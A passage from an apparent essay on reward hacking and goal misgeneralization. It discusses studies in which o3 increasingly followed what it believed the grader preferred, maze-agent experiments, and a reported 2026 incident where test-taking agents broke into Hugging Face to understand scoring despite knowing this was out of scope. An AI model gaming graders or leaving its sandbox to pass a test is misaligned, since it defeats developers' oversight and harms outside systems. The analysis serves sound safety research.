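| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs. The early copy's honesty depended only slightly on what it believed about the grader, but the late copy's depended almost entirely on it. In 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues also found that o3 increasingly chose the style it believed the grader preferred, such as one kind of quotation mark. When the documents instead set users against developers, its choices changed comparatively little during training.

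These copies had no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. Still, the results are some evidence against Turner's expectation that training won't produce agents that mainly seek reward. They aren't conclusive, because a model might follow a grader without valuing reward for its own sake, for instance because graders had usually been a good guide to what a task required.

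### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Researchers have not shown goal misgeneralization in language models as clearly as specification gaming, which requires only a task with a loophole and a model that uses it. To show goal misgeneralization, they have to establish that the reward was correct throughout training and that the model then competently pursued a different goal.

The o3 study comes closest to showing the CoinRun agent's failure in a language model. Højmark and colleagues compare a model that follows its grader to the CoinRun agent, which ran right instead of seeking the coin. But the CoinRun reward was correct in every training level, and nobody has shown that o3's graders were correct in every task. If some graders rewarded bad answers, o3 earned more reward by following the grader than by following the developers' intentions, and it may have learned to follow the grader for that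 reason.

The categories also overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates wrongly specified goals from wrongly generalised ones, but treats reward tampering as a possible case of wrong generalisation. The same behaviour can therefore be classed as either failure, depending on what happened in training.

Researchers still use small agents in mazes to get controlled evidence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape. They then trained most of the agents again with another object as the goal. The tests used mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training.

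The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. After the second stage, the agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first goal, even when those features no longer earned a reward.

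Developers train language models in several stages too, and Brown and Young say that nobody can yet predict how unexpected behaviour arises from this training. Their results suggest that an early goal can survive later training, but a maze agent has far fewer possible goals than a language model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable, so their account of the motive is provisional.

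LeCun blames the engineers. In the interview with Forlini published on 1 October 2026, he complained of leaky sandboxes, called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun said that the recent incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards. He conceded that fine-tuning alone can't fully control a language model, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He expects objective-driven systems to check safety constraints before they act, but admitted that building such systems would not be simple.

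Weaknesses in the sandbox explain how the agents could get out, but not why they tried. OpenAI had asked them to complete a test, and they pursued a passing score using methods they recognised were not allowed. Even if LeCun is right that better containment would have prevented the attack, the agents' behaviour still fits what the older record would have led people to expect.

The incident also gives some support to his design. The agents had information that the attack was out of scope, but nothing forced them to act on it. A planner with a hard constraint against leaving the test environment would have had to reject any plan it predicted would do so. Engineers would still need to define the boundary in terms the planner could compute, and the planner would keep searching for high-scoring plans that the definition failed to exclude.

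### How much does the transfer prove?

The older agents were small networks that learned one game from scratch. Language models are much larger, learn from text first and work on open-ended tasks, yet they also exploit flawed scores. This is strong evidence against the idea that the early failures came only from small, careless experiments. By 2025, developers had known about the circling boat for almost a decade and had commercial reasons to prevent similar behaviour in their products.

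The transfer is much weaker evidence about whether optimisation in general or model-free learning is to blame. Reinforcement learning on an imperfect score shaped both the boat and o3. A language model can reason in words about what a grader will check, which gives it some foresight, but it does not choose its actions by minimising an explicit cost over the predictions of a separate world model. For the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, it is closer to another model-free agent than to a planner, so its cheating hardly changes the odds between the two explanations.

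Training on text also makes language models a weaker test of whether the failures carried over. That text includes research on reward hacking, news reports about it and decades of fiction about machines that turn on their makers. A model might cheat partly because it has learned from such stories that AIs behave this way. The boat-racing agent wasn't trained on text, so imitation can't explain its circling.

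Imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation for language models either. The early and late copies of o3 were trained on the same original text, but the late one followed the grader far more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found more gaming after reinforcement learning in models that had already been trained on text. Even so, the text may have supplied ideas for cheating that reinforcement learning then strengthened. A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same text, except with all accounts of misbehaving AI removed for one of them, and then give both the same reinforcement learning.

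### Successors with more or less reinforcement learning

The evidence from language models applies most directly to successors that would rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep learning from rewards throughout their lives, and Dreamer 4's policy learns from predicted rewards inside its world model. Language models' broad knowledge of human intentions did not prevent specification gaming, so anyone who expects these agents to avoid it needs to explain why a world model would help. Short trials may also miss the problem, since the Qwen team saw many new ways of cheating only late in training.

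LeCun's planner would use little reinforcement learning, and none of the language models in these studies acted on a hand-written cost, so their cheating is only indirect evidence about his design. Karwowski and colleagues planned with an exact model and a flawed reward, so their experiments are more relevant to it, despite their tiny environments.

Using less reinforcement learning would not protect the parts of the system that learn from data against learning shortcuts. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which used labelled X-rays and no reinforcement learning to train networks to detect pneumonia. The networks learned to recognise which hospital had taken a scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. A critic or a learned cost could pick up a similar shortcut, and a planner would then search for plans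 that exploit it.

Stories about AI could influence even a planner that learned only from video and robot sensors. If engineers used a language model to turn people's requests into goals for the planner, any bad tendencies the language model had learned from those stories could affect the goals.
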